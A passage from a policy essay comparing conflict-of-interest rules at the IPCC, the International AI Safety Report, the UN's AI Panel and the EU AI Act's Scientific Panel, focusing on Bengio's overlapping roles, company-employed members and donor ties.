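The other difficulty was getting useful information from people. By 2012 every leader had returned a form, but many candidates in later elections answered "No" to all three questions. When the committee reviewed 87 forms for the 2015 elections, its members sometimes had to check the answers against candidates' CVs. The current form has many more questions, including one about posts in other climate bodies.

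In those years the committee found no conflicts of interest among the leaders and candidates it reviewed. People with serious conflicts may not have stood, or the forms may have contained too little detail to reveal them. The committee's members also mostly judge their own colleagues, which weakens confidence in this result. In 2015 they tightened the process by agreeing that nobody should review the form of a rival for the same post. Hoesung Lee, who chaired the committee and was about to be elected chair of the IPCC, handed over to a deputy during the elections.

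### The Mila contract and the LawZero grant

Bengio founded two organisations that have received British government awards. The money in both cases goes to the organisation and not to him.

DSIT held no competition before giving Mila the £720,000 contract to employ the Safety Report's writers. According to Kahl, the source for these details, the first reason in DSIT's April 2025 notice was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". The government had already chosen Bengio, and it then chose Mila because of him. This made practical sense because the writers had to answer to the chair, and if another institute had won a competition, he would have been directing that institute's staff.

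Mila still got a contract that no rival could bid for. Under the IPCC's definition, this would be a possible conflict of interest if it gave Mila an unfair advantage, even if Bengio earned nothing from it. Whether the advantage was unfair depends on whether another institute could have done the job equally well, which a competition would have shown.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires officials to assess conflicts of interest before they award a contract, including some situations that might only appear to be conflicts. DSIT prepared an assessment, and a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish it or a summary. A minister answered that the law required the government only to confirm that officials had carried out an assessment, which it had already done. The minister left open whether the government would publish a summary.

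The confidential assessment may have been thorough, but in its original form it could hardly have covered Bengio's seat on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which the government announced in July 2025, three months after the contract notice, or the grant that followed in 2026.

That grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and pays for staff and overheads on a LawZero project that Bengio leads. It is about 2.6% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. When the government announced the project, it openly described LawZero as his organisation.

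In October 2026 a peer asked another question in the Lords, about what part the advisory board plays in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, what recusal arrangements applied in the first round, and how much LawZero had received. The government gave the amount and said the board plays no part in choosing grants, but did not mention declarations or recusals. As Kahl points out, this does not mean there were none.

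The government's reply deals well with the most obvious accusation, that Bengio helped to award money to his own organisation, but it is less convincing about what happens before anyone applies. If an adviser persuaded officials to favour an approach to alignment in which his own organisation specialises, that organisation would have a better chance of funding even if the reviewers judged every application fairly. There is no evidence that anything like this happened. British guidance on grant competitions warns against tailoring a scheme to a particular applicant, though Kahl could not establish whether the guidance applies to this board.

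The grant also has some bearing on Bengio's work at the UN. OpenAI backs the Alignment Project, and Bengio co-chaired the UN Panel while it examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any of OpenAI's money went to LawZero, and the Panel's brief was unflattering to the company. But the IPCC asks its authors about research support from organisations with an interest in their subject, and readers of the brief might reasonably want to know about this grant.

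Kahl's main complaint is that officials check each decision separately. Procurement staff check contracts, reviewers assess grant applications, and those making appointments judge whether someone is suitable. They can all follow their own rules without anyone asking what it means for the same person to chair a government's report, advise its research fund and lead a project that the fund pays for. Kahl wants each institution to consider an expert's other posts when they affect its own decisions, but he does not want a global supervisor of expert appointments.

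DSIT awarded the contract, and the institute it runs manages the fund and houses most of the report's secretariat. Officials in one department could therefore have reviewed both awards, worth about £1.4 million together, and published a page on what they had considered. That seems a modest request. They could also have offered Bengio's place on the seven-member board to somebody else, and the fund would have lost one adviser. If they had instead barred LawZero from applying, the fund would have lost a project that its reviewers thought worth paying for.

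### Company employees and donors at the UN Panel

Some members of the UN Panel have a more ordinary conflict because they work for companies that sell AI. Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a large American technology firm (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce). When Guterres announced the names in February 2026, he said that all members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a UN transcript. His statement describes how he expected members to behave, but the companies still pay the salaries of these four.

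How much this matters depends on the person and the question. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news agency report, names two of the four: Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who works in a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health. If the Panel assessed whether AI can help predict crop failures, Tadesse would have useful knowledge and probably little conflict of interest.

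The brief on Hugging Face is a harder case for both of them. OpenAI competes with Google DeepMind, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main investors, so a brief that blamed OpenAI could help Barral's employer and hurt Tadesse's. This can count as a potential conflict under the IPCC's policy even if neither of them has done anything wrong, because the policy covers circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question someone's objectivity. Their employers' opposing interests offer some protection, as opposing interests did on the ozone panels, and so do the 36 members without such jobs.

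The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires its members to disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl, who criticizes the British arrangements, praises the UN for assessing candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreeing on steps such as recusal where necessary. But Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that no declarations by individual members were public. Readers of the brief cannot tell whether Barral or Tadesse stood aside from it, or whether anyone thought they needed to.

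The Panel's reliance on donors raises a similar difficulty. The General Assembly gave the Panel no budget. When a journalist asked Guterres at the February press conference how an organisation that was running out of money would support it, he said he had no doubt about finding funds for a purpose of global interest. The first report names the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues complain that it does not say how much each gave, whether they gave money or help in kind, or on what conditions.

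The Panel's private donor, the Omidyar Network, has attracted the most attention. It announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclaimer that the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted. One of the Panel's funders therefore has, or has had, a financial interest in a company whose technology the Panel assesses.

On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel published its brief, the British news outlet Byline Times ran an investigation titled *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Its summary alleges "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants" that the Panel had assessed. The headline quotes only one word from the UN, "conflicts", so it doesn't show whether the UN admitted that the ties affected the Panel's work or made a routine statement that members had declared some conflicts and the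 UN had dealt with them.

It is also hard to say what an investor in Anthropic would want from the Panel. A critical brief on OpenAI might help a competitor, but a general warning that safeguards are failing could lead to rules that cost every developer money. The tie matters a lot if the donor paid for a particular brief, but hardly at all if it gave a small sum with no conditions. Publishing the amounts and conditions would largely settle how much the tie matters.

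Such disclosures can be short. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, added a note that it had itself received grants from the Omidyar Network.

### How the rules compare

Tucker and colleagues contrast the UN Panel with three other bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The table adds the two AI bodies that have published their own rules. A dash marks points that Tucker and colleagues do not cover.

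| Body | Declarations of interest | Exclusion and recusal | Terms and spokespeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC before the 2010 review | No general policy | No general policy | A chair could win a second term |
| IPCC today | Confidential; a committee or the working group's leaders review them | Recusal or sale of the interest; rare exceptions for unique authors | Review recommended one assessment per chair and guidelines on who may speak |
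| WHO | Disclosed ahead of meetings and reports | – | – |
| EMA | Public, in a searchable database | – | – |
| EU AI Act's Scientific Panel | Public, on a Commission website | No job or contract with an AI provider; members can lose a task if roles clash | Two years, renewable; chair's term renewable once |
| UN Panel | Required, but not public as of July 2026 | Recusal agreed where necessary, according to Kahl | Three years; co-chairs brief the General Assembly |
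| Safety Report (2024 rules) | Reports should be transparent about contributors' interests | No rule | No limit and no rule on who may speak |

The EU's Scientific Panel has the strictest rules of the AI bodies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for a provider of AI systems, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their term. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) applied the same test from the date of application. The UN Panel's four company employees would almost certainly have been ineligible for the EU panel.

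Applicants also had to list jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, voting advisory roles and research support going back five years, as well as relevant circumstances of close relatives. Because the form covers unpaid posts in government bodies, it picks up conflicts of role as well as financial interests.

Bengio also sits on this panel. On a plain reading of the form, he should declare his posts in Britain and Canada and the LawZero grant. Members must also update their declarations when their interests change. If officials apply the rules as written, the public should be able to learn more about his interests from a European advisory panel than from either of the international assessments he has led.

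The regulation also has a rule for conflicting duties. The Commission can ask a member to evaluate a company's model on the Commission's behalf. If this would make it hard for the member to carry out a task for the panel impartially, the Commission has to give that task to someone else. The rule covers only work for the Commission, so it would not apply to conflicts with a member's duties to the UN or a national government.

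The UN Panel may not need rules this strict. The EU's experts can alert regulators to a risk from a particular company's model, which could cost that company a great deal, so it would be unacceptable for a rival's employee to vote on the alert. The UN Panel has no comparable power. The Commission can also turn people away more easily, because its expert panel has 60 members and a reserve list of qualified applicants.

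The Safety Report has the least detailed rules. In the 2024 document, the UK government promised transparency about contributors' interests but did not make anyone responsible for judging whether an interest was a problem. The chair picks the writers, so he could presumably deal with a writer's conflict by choosing someone else. The document gives no guidance on what should happen if the chair himself has a conflict.

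Governments settle the conflict policies of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, but Oweke explains that they could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel. They left its procedures to the Panel's bureau, which consists of the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. As co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa therefore have to help write rules that will apply to themselves. Letting governments write the rules would avoid this, but a government could then try to use them to remove a member it disliked.

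### What each rule costs in expertise

Disclosure is the least disruptive option, because nobody has to leave. It reveals hidden interests so that others can judge how much weight to give a person's advice. A few experts may decide not to apply if they would have to publish their investments and their relatives' circumstances. The larger problem is that a panel may treat disclosure as sufficient. It can publish that a member works for Google DeepMind and then let that member draft a section on Google's models. Tucker and colleagues therefore want the UN Panel to combine public declarations with a standing committee and rules on recusal.

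Recusal removes a person from a specific decision and leaves them free to work on everything else. The closer the decision is to the person's expertise, the more the work loses. The Safety Report would lose little if Bengio stood aside while other writers assessed whether the EU's Code works, since plenty of people who did not help to draft the Code could do that. But if he stood aside from everything to do with loss of control because LawZero works on it, the report would lose one of its leading experts on one of its main subjects.

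A panel can keep some of the knowledge of a person who stands aside. A publication from Stockholm University on protecting a science-policy panel from industry influence recommends keeping experts with a conflict of interest out of decisions and core work while letting them contribute. The industry council that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed to the UN, alongside one for civil society, would serve a similar purpose. Under either arrangement, an engineer could tell the UN Panel how a company tests its models and then leave the members to decide what to write. But the engineer might speak less freely than a full member would, and would not be there to correct a mistake in the draft.

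A cooling-off period makes people wait between leaving one post and taking another. It is meant to prevent a researcher from leaving an AI company and immediately assessing its products, perhaps while still hoping to return. Neither the IPCC nor the EU's panel requires one. The IPCC asks only about current interests, on the grounds that expired ones cannot reasonably affect behaviour, although it counts a pending job application as current. The EU asks about the past five years but excludes people only for present ties.

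In AI, this rule could waste useful expertise. Someone who left a leading developer two years ago knows how it worked then, and much of that knowledge is now out of date. Applying the wait only to work on the former employer's own models would allow more of the person's knowledge to be used. Cooling-off periods also don't address Bengio's situation, since he holds his posts at the same time.

Term limits address influence that builds up over years, as colleagues get used to deferring to one person and governments stop looking for anyone else. They also mean losing experience, and how much depends on the length of the term. The InterAcademy Council's limit of one assessment gave an IPCC chair six or seven years. The Safety Report has published a full edition roughly once a year, so the same limit there would remove a chair who had barely learned the job. The EU's rule, which allows a chair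 two terms of two years, seems a better fit for a field that moves this fast. Nobody yet knows whether anyone else can do what Bengio does at the Safety Report, and a term limit would also make it necessary to find out.

An assessment can name separate spokespeople to address the confusion that arises when a chair who campaigns for a policy also presents the findings. It keeps almost all of its scientific expertise, because every member stays and only the presenter changes. The UN Panel could, for example, ask a vice-chair with no public position on licensing to present a brief on loss of control. Diplomats would lose the chance to question the best-known member at the briefing, and a less experienced speaker might give worse answers, though diplomats could still invite Bengio to speak in a personal capacity.

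These rules do little about a conflict of roles in which both posts are legitimate and neither brings the holder any money. To address such conflicts, institutions need to decide which posts one person should not hold together. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* explains why many prefer not to make that decision. The partnership, which absorbed the council that told the IPCC to be rigorous, argues that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, and that a position that appears to create a conflict may bring "much needed insights and expertise". It rejects rigid standards, judges each case separately and relies heavily on the nominating academy.

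Judging conflicts case by case keeps good people whom a fixed rule would exclude. But an academy that nominates someone usually wants to see them appointed, and the person who knows a candidate best may be the least likely to object. This method also considers each appointment separately, which Kahl criticises in Britain's case. A fixed rule can be narrow enough to avoid losing most of the good people. For instance, an assessment could bar its chair from advising a fund that pays the chair's own organisation, but still let the chair advise ministers, draft codes and lead research.
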